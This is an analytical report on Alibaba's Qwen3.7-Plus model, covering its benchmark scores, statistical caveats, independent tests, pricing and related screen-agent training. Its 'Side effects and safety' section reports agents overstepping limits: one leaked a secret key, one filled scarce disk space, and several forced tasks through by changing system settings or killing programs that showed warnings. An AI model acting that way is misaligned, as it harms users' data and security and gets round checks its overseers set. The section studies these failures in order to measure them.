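| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs by typing commands | 70.3 | DeepSeek 67.9, Kimi 66.7, Gemini 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software projects | 77.7 | Opus 80.8, DeepSeek 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make longer, harder changes to such projects | 57.6 | Kimi 59.5, DeepSeek 59.0, GLM-5.1 58.8, Opus 57.3 |
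| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fix faults in several programming languages | 75.8 | Opus 77.5 |
| Claw-Eval | Carry out everyday requests as an agent | 62.7 | Opus 70.4 |
| BFCL-V4 | Make correct tool calls | 72.9 | Opus 76.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90.3 | Opus 91.3, DeepSeek 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from many subjects | 34.7 | Opus 40.0 |
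| MRCR-v2 | Retrieve one of several similar passages from a long text | 91.7 | Opus 84.0, DeepSeek 74.4 |

### Screens

The lead on ScreenSpot Pro is new to this generation. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 68.2, about the same as Gemini and GPT-5.4, and the largest open Qwen3.5 scored 65.6. Qwen3.7-Plus gained almost eleven points on its predecessor in two months. Size alone can't explain the gain, because the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B had already scored 70.3, according to Build Fast with AI. The best reported scores are between 75 and 82, according to the same review, so Qwen3.7-Plus led the models in Alibaba's table but may not have held the record.

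On AndroidWorld, Plus scored 81.0%, slightly above the 80.0% that people achieved. It also passed the specialist UI-Venus-1.5, which had beaten Qwen3.5 by almost eleven points in February, but by only 3.4 points. Plus's OSWorld-Verified score is just above the human figure of about 72%, but people were tested on the original OSWorld, before XLANG Lab repaired the checks.

Whether a lead means much depends on the number of tasks. If two models pass shares p₁ and p₂ of n tasks, a rough standard error for the gap between them is:

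SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks alone. ScreenSpot Pro has 1,581 instructions, and Plus's lead of 10.9 points over Gemini is about seven times the standard error of 1.6 points. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so the standard error is 5.6 points and the lead of 10.3 falls just short of two standard errors. Plus and GPT-5.4 were in effect tied on OSWorld-Verified, where GPT-5.4's lead of 1.7 points, or roughly six of the 361 tasks, is about half a standard error.

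The two models were tested on the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The formula doesn't account for this, so it is a little too cautious. But it also leaves out differences in how each company ran its tests, which can easily be larger than either effect.

If an agent grounded each click correctly with probability 0.79 and could not retry, it would get through eight clicks only 15% of the time, compared with 6% at 0.70, and would complete 50 clicks about once in 130,000 attempts. Build Fast with AI argues that small gains in grounding multiply over a long job, but these figures don't support its claim that the difference between 70% and 79% separates an agent that finishes reliably from one that fails by the eighth step.

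Plus could not have passed 73% of OSWorld's desktop tasks if it missed clicks as often as it does on ScreenSpot Pro. ScreenSpot Pro deliberately uses tiny targets, and most buttons in ordinary work are larger. An agent can also take another screenshot and click again after a miss. The score is useful for comparing models on dense professional software, but it doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary click will land.

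Dunjie Lu, a research intern on the Qwen team, said that Plus's gains over Qwen3.6-Plus extended from general desktop tasks to data engineering and scientific research, as quoted by nextgengadgetsai. ScreenSpot Pro cannot test that claim because it requires only one click at a time.

### Thinking off, and the odd score for Opus

According to Digital Applied, Alibaba ran ScreenSpot Pro and OSWorld on its own harness with thinking mode off, while the rivals may have run with reasoning on. That would make the comparison uneven, but not necessarily in Plus's favour. Reasoning usually helps a model plan a desktop task over dozens of steps, so Plus might score higher than 73.3 on OSWorld with thinking on. Finding a button, as in ScreenSpot Pro, requires less reasoning, and a model may do as well or better if it answers at once. Alibaba may also have tried both settings and reported the better result.

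The harness is a bigger concern, especially for Opus 4.6. It scored 49.5, almost 18 points below GPT-5.4, though it is among the leaders on most of the coding tests. Weak visual perception is one possible explanation, but the setup could also have lowered the score in at least three ways.

A harness can misread a model's coordinates, for instance by treating a position in pixels as one on Qwen's scale of 0 to 1,000. But such a mistake would normally push a score close to zero, so it is unlikely to explain the 49.5 unless it affected only some screenshots.

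Shrinking the image is more plausible. If a service halves the width of a 3,840-pixel screenshot before the model reads it, a target 76 pixels wide becomes 38 pixels wide, and the text on it may be illegible. A model that receives the full image has a large advantage on a test made of such targets.

The third possibility is zooming, which added 29 points to one model's ScreenSpot Pro score in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

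A later listing gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 87.9 on ScreenSpot Pro, 38 points above Opus 4.6, which is a very large gap for two versions of one model so close together. Better vision, larger images and a zoom tool could each have contributed, but it is unclear whether Opus 4.8 had a zoom tool for that test. If it did, the fair comparison would be with Plus using the same tool. Testing both models on the same full-size screenshots, with and without zoom, would show how they compare under equal conditions.

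*Qwen 3.7 Plus for Free* predicted that even a stronger Claude was unlikely to close so wide a gap. The listed score suggests the prediction was wrong, or at least that the gap depended heavily on the test conditions. Plus's lead over Gemini and GPT-5.4 looks more reliable, since those two scored within a point of each other and close to Qwen3.6-Plus.

### Photographs, puzzles, video and roads

Opus 4.6 did even worse on BabyVision, where it scored 12.6 against Plus's 64.7. Alibaba Cloud describes the test as a measure of early visual cognition and spatial reasoning. It covers abilities that people acquire before they can read, so written knowledge helps little. That would explain why Opus scored so low on BabyVision yet matched Plus at 46.3 on MMBC, which requires combining visual information with information from the web. The other models compared on MMBC scored between 18 and 28.

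Plus's nine-point lead over Gemini on BabyVision could also come partly from running code. Plus wrote and ran programs in Alibaba's puzzle demonstrations, and it would have had an advantage if it could do the same during the test and its rivals could not.

Results were more mixed on images that require expert knowledge. The Decoder reports that Plus fell short of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions about images such as scans. Second-hand copies of the launch tables list Plus at 71.0 on that test, 90.3 on MathVision (mathematics problems with diagrams) and 85.9 on CharXiv (questions about charts from scientific papers). They list GPT-5.4 at 91.0 on MathVision.

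Alibaba Cloud's summary nevertheless says that Plus leads on MathVision and on OSWorld-Verified, where GPT-5.4 scored higher. Both gaps are small enough to call ties, but Plus doesn't lead on either benchmark, so the rest of the summary's list is harder to rely on.

In visual reasoning, the list also includes HiPhO, which uses physics olympiad problems, and ERQA, which tests the spatial understanding a robot needs. For video, it includes VideoMMMU, MLVU, TVBench and LVBench. VideoMMMU tests whether a model can learn from a lecture, and TVBench tests whether it follows the order of events. A model could do well on VideoMMMU by reading the slides and still fail TVBench. LVBench tests whether a model can find information in very long recordings.

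The driving benchmarks listed are LingoQA, Ego3D-Bench, SURDS and VLADBench. Alibaba Cloud says its improvements in this area lay a foundation for autonomous driving and robots. The summary gives no scores for the video and driving tests, so the size of any lead is unknown. Answering questions about recorded road scenes is also much easier than driving, since a model can get full marks even if it takes three seconds to notice a cyclist.

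### Code and tool use

Plus scored 70.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 2.4 points ahead of DeepSeek and 6.8 ahead of Gemini, and The Decoder counts terminal work among its strengths. Both leads are uncertain because the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each is worth more than a point. The standard error of the gap with DeepSeek is about seven points, and even the lead over Gemini is only about one standard error.

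The result still matters for a hybrid agent because Plus at least roughly matched leading text models in a terminal while adding much better vision. Plus also beat Qwen3.5, which scored 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2 in February, by almost 18 points, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

Some of that gain could come from the test conditions. Alibaba Cloud's notes for the Qwen3.7-Max tables list a five-hour limit, 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Qwen's earlier notes for Qwen3.6-27B list a three-hour limit, 32 cores and 48 gigabytes. Extra time helps an agent that has to restart a failed build, but fewer cores make each build slower, so it is unclear which conditions were easier. Both sets of scores are averages of five runs, which reduces the effect of luck in any one run but doesn't make up for the small number of tasks.

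Alibaba wrote those notes for Max but probably tested Plus in much the same way, since the two sets of tables share scores for rivals. In both, for example, Opus scores 80.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 91.3 on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek scores 67.9 on Terminal-Bench.

The SWE-bench benchmarks give a model a real software project and a description of a fault or missing feature. The model edits the code, and the project's tests check whether the change works. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, Plus was about three points behind Opus and DeepSeek. That gap is about 15 tasks, or a little over one standard error. On SWE-bench Pro, Plus trailed Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM-5.1 by between 1.2 and 1.9 points and led Opus by 0.3, though Digital Applied wrongly describes it as below Opus. None of these gaps is large enough to justify choosing one model over another.

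Alibaba Cloud says Alibaba also corrected problematic tasks in SWE-bench Pro and ran every model on the corrected version. The SWE-bench Pro scores in Alibaba's table are therefore comparable with one another, but not with scores that other companies report on the original test.

Repairing a benchmark is reasonable when its checks reject correct answers, as XLANG Lab found with OSWorld, but it is riskier when a competitor makes the repairs. Engineers who look for faulty tasks among their own model's failures will find the ones that hurt their model and may miss those that hurt others. SWE-bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks, so 15 such repairs would add two points to Plus's score, more than the gap between Plus and Kimi. Alibaba's notes don't give the number of corrections. Plus still scored below three Chinese rivals, so deliberate bias is an unlikely explanation for the result.

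Alibaba ran the SWE-bench tests in its own harness, which provides a terminal and file-editing tools. A rival model built around different tools could score lower in that harness than in the software its developer recommends. Anthropic, for example, develops Claude alongside Claude Code.

Opus had a clearer advantage on two tests of general agent work, leading Plus by 7.7 points on Claw-Eval and by 3.8 on BFCL-V4. BFCL-V4 mostly checks whether a model chooses the right tool and fills in the details correctly, such as the city and date when calling a weather service. A mistake in a tool call can spoil a long task even when the model has understood the request, so this may be Plus's most important weakness as an agent.

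The Decoder reported that Qwen3.7-Plus led on long-horizon planning. It scored 62.3 on DeepPlanning, according to second-hand copies of the benchmark tables.

nextgengadgetsai sums up the launch scores as "competitive, yet sub state-of-the-art" and says that Plus falls below many leading American models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That is a fair description of tool use and reasoning, but it doesn't fit screen work, where the same article has Plus well ahead of both.

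### How close Plus came to Max

In a post on X that traeai collected, Qwen wrote that Plus's text performance "approaches Max-tier models across the board". Comparing Plus's scores with those in Alibaba Cloud's launch post for Qwen3.7-Max shows where this claim holds.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen3.7-Max | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 70.3 | 69.7 | +0.6 |
| BFCL-V4 | 72.9 | 75.0 | −2.1 |
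| GPQA Diamond | 90.3 | 92.4 | −2.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 75.8 | 78.3 | −2.5 |
| Claw-Eval | 62.7 | 65.2 | −2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.7 | 80.4 | −2.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.6 | 60.6 | −3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.7 | 41.4 | −6.7 |

Most of these differences are small, and several could be noise on their own, but together they are more convincing because Plus trails Max on seven of the eight tests. If the two models were equally good and the tests independent, Plus would trail on at least seven only 3.5% of the time. The three SWE-bench tests overlap in what they measure, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. Max is probably slightly better at coding and at text-based agent tasks. Plus leads by 0.6 on Terminal-Bench, but that is about half a task, which is too small to be a reason to prefer it there.

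The claim does not hold for the hardest reasoning tests. Plus trailed Max by 6.7 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Apex, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, Max scored 44.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 38.3, while Plus scored 22.7 according to second-hand copies of the tables. A developer with hard mathematical work therefore had better options than Plus, even among Chinese models.

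This difference is harder to see on easier tests because both models score near the top of the scale. On GPQA Diamond, Plus trails Max by only 2.1 points, but it got 9.7% of the questions wrong and Max 7.6%, so Plus made about 28% more errors. Opus scored one point higher than Plus, a difference of about two questions out of 198.

Differences in thinking settings make these figures harder to reproduce. For the reasoning tests, Alibaba Cloud recommends an instruction that sets the reasoning effort to "xhigh" and tells the model to check its assumptions. On Terminal-Bench, the model could decide at each turn whether to think at length. On the screen tests, thinking was off. If Alibaba tested Plus this way throughout, its scores come from three different modes. A customer who runs a hybrid agent in only one mode may not get the advertised results in both screen control and difficult reasoning.

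### Retrieval from long texts

Plus had one of its clearest leads over other text models on MRCR-v2. The version Alibaba used hides eight similar items in a text of up to 128,000 tokens and asks for a particular one. For example, a conversation might contain eight poems about rivers, and the model has to reproduce the third, so it must keep track of their order as well as find them.

Qwen3.7-Plus scored 91.7, compared with 85.9 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 84.0 for Opus 4.6 and 74.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The result is encouraging for an agent that has to remember which price it saw on each of eight pages.

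Digital Applied uses this score to justify the model's million-token context window, but the test covers only about an eighth of that length. A model can retrieve well at 128,000 tokens and much worse at 900,000, where it has many more similar passages to mix up. The test is also text-only, so it doesn't measure how well Plus retrieves a figure from an old screenshot.

### Newer and cheaper rivals

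Alibaba compared Plus with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although nextgengadgetsai's price table shows that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were already on sale in launch week. *Qwen 3.7 Plus for Free* notes that Opus 4.8 could widen Claude's lead on the coding and reasoning tests where Plus already trailed. Build Fast with AI reports a score of 74.6 for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which isn't directly comparable with Plus's 70.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

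Alibaba had some excuse for leaving out Opus 4.8. A video review from 29 May, days before the launch, still described it as new, and running dozens of tests on another company's model takes time. Still, the tables compare Plus with a recent generation of American models, not the best ones a customer could buy at launch. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* does compare Alibaba's later screen agent with Opus 4.8.

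Price affects the comparison as much as the choice of rivals does. The table below applies the list prices reported by nextgengadgetsai to the earlier example of 1,000 uncached calls, each with 50,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. It assumes every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Model | 1,000 calls | SWE-bench Pro | ScreenSpot Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | $22 | 57.6 | 79.0 |
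| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $23 | 59.0 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | $54 | 59.5 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | $77 | 58.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $118 | – | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | $148 | – | 67.4 |

For screen work, Plus had both the best score and the lowest price in this group. The same calls would have cost about $288 on Opus 4.8, nearly thirteen times as much. For text-only coding, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost almost the same as Plus and scored slightly higher on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Based on these figures, a team that never needed images had little reason to choose Plus.

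Digital Applied divided ScreenSpot Pro scores by the price of a million input tokens. It got about 198 points per dollar for Plus but gave no figures for the rivals. At the list prices above, Gemini would get 34 and GPT-5.4 would get 27. The measure is a poor guide because a low enough price can outweigh poor accuracy. A model that found only 20% of the targets would beat Plus if it cost five cents per million input tokens.

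The cost per correct click is more informative. A correct click would cost about 0.4 cents with Plus and 3 cents with GPT-5.4, assuming a request the size of the one in Alibaba's GUI-Plus example and success rates equal to the ScreenSpot Pro scores. Neither figure includes the damage from a wrong click, which can far exceed these amounts if, for example, it deletes a file.

Step 3.7 Flash is another cheap multimodal model. It has open weights and accepts images and video. Build Fast with AI lists it at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.15 per million output tokens, so the same 1,000 calls would cost about $12. Build Fast with AI recommends Step 3.7 Flash to buyers who want to run the model themselves, and Plus to those who need the most accurate clicks from a hosted service.

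## What tests by others found

Outside testers found Qwen3.7-Plus capable for its price, but wordy and poor at finishing long computer tasks. It completed only 3 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

### What the long answers cost

At launch, Plus ranked 53rd of 164 models on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm called this "well above average", according to Digital Applied. Plus was slower than most, ranking roughly 101st of the 164 at about 53 tokens per second. Such ranks depend heavily on the list, and at around the same time Design for Online's *Qwen* placed Plus 11th of 374 models for reasoning ability.

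Plus wrote about 110 million output tokens during the June tests, compared with a median of 29 million. To see how this offsets a low price, multiply the price by the ratio of the two:

$1.60 × 110 / 29 ≈ $6.07

A model that produced the median number of tokens could therefore cost about $6 per million output tokens, and its answers would cost as much in total as Plus's. Qwen3.7-Max was just as wordy. Digital Applied reported in May that it produced 97 million tokens, while the median was about 24 million.

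Artificial Analysis has since changed the index's tests and scale, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Max's score of 56.6 in May was on version 4.0, while Plus's score of 26 is on version 4.3. The table uses version 4.3 throughout. It comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) vs. Qwen3.7 Plus*, which compares Plus with a more expensive model that OpenAI released in July.

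| Measure | Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 26 | 44 |
| AutomationBench-AA (workflows in online business software) | 17% | 55% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 1% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36% | 47% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 73% | 82% |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.27 | $3.08 |
| Output tokens per task | 36,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.33 | $1.18 |
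| Generation time per task | 616 seconds | 295 seconds |

The average price assumes that 70% of tokens are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. By that measure, Sol costs 11.5 times as much as Plus, but only 3.6 times as much per task.

Longer answers explain only part of the difference. At $1.60 per million, 36,000 output tokens cost about 6 cents, so the other 27 cents of Plus's cost per task went to input. Sol spent about 40 cents on output and 78 on input. Sol's prices for new and cached input are both ten times Plus's, so if caching worked equally well for both, Plus read about 3.5 times as much input per task. It probably took more steps, and a harness resends the history at every step, so a long answer early in a task can add to the cost of each later step.

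Plus's longer outputs also take more time. It spent twice as long as Sol generating text for each task, although it generates text only about 14% more slowly.

The Humanity's Last Exam result is close to the 34.7 that Alibaba reported, so at least one launch score has some independent support. The 1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 doesn't contradict Alibaba's 70.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, because the newer test is so much harder that even Sol passed only a quarter of it.

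Plus also scored 1 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual reliability scored from −100 to 100, while Sol scored 21. Artificial Analysis adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. Plus's score means that it gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

Artificial Analysis does not describe any of the ten tests in the index as a test of screen work, so a company can learn little from the overall score about how accurately Plus clicks.

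### Fifth laboratory, sixteenth model

Arena's vision ranking, like its text ranking, comes from people who vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. CodeSOTA's *AI Vision Arena*, a page that tracks the ranking, lists chart reading and document analysis among the skills tested.

Reports at launch disagreed about Plus's rank. A Chinese article from 2 June, summarised in traeai's *什么是 Vision Arena*, placed Qwen3.7-Plus in the global top five and first in China, while other reports put it 16th. Both versions seem to come from a May post, shared by Alibaba Cloud, in which Arena wrote that the Plus preview made Alibaba "the #5 lab, ranking #16 overall". Either the article or its summary therefore mistook Alibaba's rank among laboratories for the model's rank. The claim about China was correct for the preview, which SuanNi also reported as the highest-ranked Chinese model.

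A developer whose best model is in 16th place can rank fifth among developers if the 15 models above it come from only four companies. In CodeSOTA's snapshot of the ranking, Google held six of the top 20 places.

The votes reflect how people judge a model's answer about a picture, not whether the model can find a button and click it.

### Three tasks out of 108

OSWorld 2.0 directly tests how well models operate a computer through its screen. XLANG Lab introduced it in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), arguing that high scores on the original OSWorld overstated progress because its tasks were short and narrow. The median task in the new version takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original.

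The new tasks also change while the agent works. In one, an agent fills in a purchase order under budget rules that a manager has posted in a chat channel. New messages then make an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the approved vendor. An agent that clicks every button correctly but never rechecks the channel will submit the wrong order. Other tasks leave out information that the agent has to request from a simulated user.

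XLANG Lab checks the final state of each task against 27 checkpoints on average and publishes two scores. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. The binary score, as Epoch AI explains, counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint. On a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that passes 26 gets a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

The 2.8% for Qwen3.7-Plus is its binary score, and its partial score was 21.5%. The table compares it with other models that XLANG Lab also limited to one action per step, with a maximum of 500 steps. The last column shows the total cost of a model's run divided by the number of tasks the model completed.

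| Model | Completed | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 | $411 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 | $258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $268 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | $143 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | $137 |

Plus came last, but MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 completed only two more tasks each, a difference that could easily be luck. With three successes in 108 attempts, Plus's true completion rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The gap to the three Claude models is much clearer, since each had nearly twice Plus's partial score or more. Plus was cheaper than Claude per completed task, but that comparison excludes the cost of finding and cleaning up after the 105 attempts it didn't complete.

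Digital Applied's earlier comparison listed M3 as a text-only model, but M3 worked from screenshots in this test. In Yutori's ranking, it scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly above Plus's 73.3%. M3 also has open weights and cost less per attempt, so Plus had a serious rival for cheap screen work from the start.

Sources disagree about whether Plus was allowed to reason at length. According to XLANG Lab's paper, thinking was off, while the leaderboards of Yutori and Snorkel AI, a research partner on the benchmark, list it as on. The token counts suggest that the paper is right. Plus generated 28,900 tokens over an average of 173.5 steps, or about 167 per step, which leaves little room for reasoning beyond the action. Opus 4.8, at its highest thinking level, generated about 1,360 per step. Plus might have done better with thinking on.

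More steps helped a little. Snorkel AI reported that with a limit of 300 steps, Plus completed two tasks and had a partial score of 16.6%. But it used only about a third of the 500-step limit on average, so it usually stopped for a reason other than running out of steps. XLANG Lab classified 18% of Plus's attempts as mostly "churn", meaning the agent kept searching, retrying or changing its approach without settling on one that worked. Only M3 had a higher share, at 24%, and these two models also had the most attempts that scored zero.

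The benchmark is only partly independent of Alibaba. Its advisers include Dayiheng Liu of the Qwen team, and its core contributors include Dunjie Lu, the Qwen intern who described Plus's desktop gains at launch. These ties make a bias against Plus unlikely.

### How 73.3% and 2.8% fit together

The low score on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't show that Alibaba's 73.3% on OSWorld-Verified was wrong, because other models' scores also fell sharply. Opus 4.8 went from 83.5% on the older test to 18.5% on the new one. The thinking setting probably doesn't explain Qwen3.7-Plus's drop, since Alibaba also ran OSWorld-Verified with thinking off.

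Compounding failures could turn a modest gap on short tasks into a large one on long tasks. If each long task were equivalent to ten of the older tasks in a row, with no chance to repair a failure, Plus would finish 4.5% of them (0.733¹⁰) and Opus 4.8 would finish 16.5%. Both figures are fairly close to the actual results, though two models are far too few to confirm the explanation.

The failures XLANG Lab describes support the idea that long tasks require different skills. Across the models it examined, agents could usually click and write code well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and fixing them.

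Better grounding doesn't fix these problems. At launch, Plus led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about ten points on both ScreenSpot Pro and AndroidWorld. But Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists a partial score of 30.6% for Gemini and 21.5% for Plus. Gemini could send several actions at once, which may have helped it, but the figure comes from Alibaba.

The 73.3% is therefore useful for estimating how often Plus will finish a job of a few minutes in one or two programs. The 2.8% is a much better guide for an afternoon's work across email, a spreadsheet and a company portal. Claude Opus 5 later completed 44.3% of that harder test, according to Snorkel AI.

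### Giving the model a manager and an auditor

A harness can fix some of Plus's weakness on long tasks without changing the model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built one that divides a task among three roles. A manager chooses the next piece of work, an executor does it, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. All three roles normally use the same model, but each starts with a separate context.

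After round i, the manager makes this update:

(Sᵢ₊₁, qᵢ₊₁, cᵢ₊₁) = Φ(T, Sᵢ, Vᵢ)

Φ is the manager's decision process. T is the original task, Sᵢ is the record of what is done and what remains, and Vᵢ is all audit reports so far. The manager produces a new record, a decision q (continue, finish, report that it is stuck, or ask the user) and, if work remains, a description c of the next piece.

The inputs exclude the executor's own account of its work. If the executor reports saving an invoice, the manager marks the invoice as saved only after the auditor has found the file. The harness also discards the executor's screenshots and reasoning after each round, so an early mistake doesn't stay in the context for the rest of the task.

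Ma and colleagues work at Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, so theirs isn't an outside test. They were also promoting a harness, which gave them a reason to make the improvement look large. They report these results for Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Test | Ordinary harness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 2.8% | 8.3% |

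The best evidence comes from WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine clicking, commands, code and browsing, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). That mix suits a model that Alibaba sells as a hybrid agent. Ma and colleagues ran Plus both ways themselves, using Claude Code each time. Plus gained 29 points, almost five standard errors, and improved in all eight subject areas. In the weakest area, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 66.7%.

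The gain on Terminal-Bench is only about one standard error if version 2.1 has the same 89 tasks as version 2.0. On OSWorld 2.0, Ma and colleagues' agent completed six more tasks than the agent in XLANG Lab's run. Some of that improvement may come from extra tools, because Ma and colleagues' agent could use a command line directly as well as the screen.

They also note that their best WeaveBench score is nearly double the highest official one, 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. But their agents had full administrator rights on the test machine, while the official runs used an ordinary account, so this doesn't show that Plus is better than Opus. Official scores can also depend heavily on the harness. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks with Claude Code but only 13.2% with OpenAI's Codex CLI, a difference as large as many of those between models.

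The harness also raised Opus's completion rate on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, from 20.0% to 34.3%. Separate checking therefore seems to address a general weakness of agents. It requires extra model calls, but these are cheap with Plus.

### Side effects and safety

An agent can complete a task and still cause damage, so XLANG Lab added checks to some OSWorld 2.0 tasks for side effects such as leaked passwords, damaged documents and weakened security settings. In one case, an agent published a software project along with a secret access key that someone had left in a file. In another, an agent downloaded 372 megabytes of audio even though it had seen that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained.

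XLANG Lab also reviewed 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 108 each, for cases where the agent forced a task to completion. In a third of them, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for instance by changing system settings or killing a program that showed a warning. Opus did this in 45 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 27.

These counts don't include Qwen3.7-Plus, and its low completion rate is weak evidence about its safety. An agent that stops early has fewer chances to cause harm, so a better harness could expose risks that didn't appear when the model failed to finish tasks. The checks also don't measure resistance to malicious instructions on a web page, which matters most for an agent that browses with a user's accounts open.

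## July to December 2026: the Qwen models that followed

Qwen3.7-Plus was Alibaba's most advanced general model with vision for two months, until Qwen3.8-Max brought image and video input to the top tier on 3 August. On 26 August, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash, which it presented as roughly equal to Plus at less than half the price. Another Alibaba team had already published Qwen-UI-Agent in July, a specialist model with 27 billion parameters that outscored Plus on every screen test run on both models.

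### One list of actions for mouse and terminal

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* is the fullest account Alibaba has published of how it trains a model to operate screens. The company's MAI-UI team wrote the report and built its agent from Qwen3.5-27B. The team compares the agent with Plus but doesn't describe how Plus was trained, so Alibaba may have trained Plus quite differently.

At each step t, the agent receives an observation in up to three parts, then produces some reasoning and one or more actions:

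o_t = (o_t^GUI, o_t^CLI, o_t^API)

(r_t, a_t) = π(I, o_t, h_t)

The three parts of o_t are a screenshot, the output of a command and the response from an outside service such as a search engine. π is the model, I is the user's instruction and h_t is the history of earlier steps. r_t is the reasoning and a_t is the list of actions.

The permitted actions include `click`, `type` and `drag` for the screen and `cli_command` for the command line. A command goes directly to the computer, so the agent doesn't have to find and open a terminal window first. The harness returns the output, any error message and a new screenshot together. The agent can also use `ask_user` to get missing information or approval for a payment. Accounts of the server purchase in June included no mention of such approval.

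In one task, the agent had to find a photograph of a particular city among many candidates. It ran a script that pasted them all onto one sheet, looked at the sheet once, and then used the mouse again to edit the presentation. Commands made up 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0.

The agent can also send several actions in one turn, which the team calls batching. In one case it sent 21 actions that filled in an email and opened the window for choosing an attachment. It stopped there because it had to see the files before choosing one. On OSWorld 2.0, 41.6% of actions came in batches, which averaged 3.1 actions each. If that share counts individual actions, 100 actions take about 72 turns. Each turn saved also means one less screenshot to process. However, if a pop-up appears partway through a batch, the remaining clicks may land on it.

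### Training in 10,000 sandboxes

The MAI-UI team trained separate experts for different kinds of work, such as phones, desktops and websites, and merged them into one model. It then used two stages of reinforcement learning. The first, action RL, gives each single action a reward:

r_t = F_t(w_type C_t + w_arg C_t Q_t − λ_sens S_t − λ_rep L_t)

F_t is 1 if the action has a valid format and 0 otherwise. C_t scores the type of action, and Q_t scores its details, such as how close a click came to its target. Because the formula multiplies C_t by Q_t, a perfectly aimed click gets no credit if the agent should have typed instead. S_t penalises mistakes with sensitive actions, L_t penalises repetition, and the w and λ terms are weights. On a set of situations where agents tend to get stuck in loops, this stage raised the success rate from 72.9% to 82.4%.

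The second stage, online RL, rewards whole tasks. The model makes K attempts at a task, and a program checks the final state of each and gives it a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then strengthens or weakens the behaviour in attempt i according to its advantage:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (Std(r₁, …, r_K) + ε)

Here r̄ is the average reward, Std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The team therefore spent most of the attempts on tasks the model could sometimes solve. It occasionally retried tasks the model had always failed and moved them into full training once the model began to succeed.

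This takes many attempts, some of them more than 100 steps long. Alibaba ran up to 10,000 sandboxes (isolated simulated phones, computers and browsers) at once. This number reflects speed more than variety, because many sandboxes can be copies of one another, and the simulated phone had only 20 apps. To add variety, the team had AI agents invent starting states, such as the phone of a PhD student with matching emails, photos and calendar entries. They produced about 10,000 tasks, with programs to check the results.

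XLANG Lab had found that agents often submit work without checking it. Online RL made the agent check its work more often. It changed something with a command and then looked at the result on screen in 52.4% of attempts, up from 40.2%. In one example, the earlier version relied on text recognition to read a receipt and recorded an outgoing payment as income. The later version opened the image and entered the amount correctly.

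### How far the specialist passed Plus

The table shows the MAI-UI team's figures for the 27-billion-parameter version and for Plus.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen-UI-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Pro, without zoom | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| ScreenSpot Pro, with zoom | 79.0% | 81.5% |
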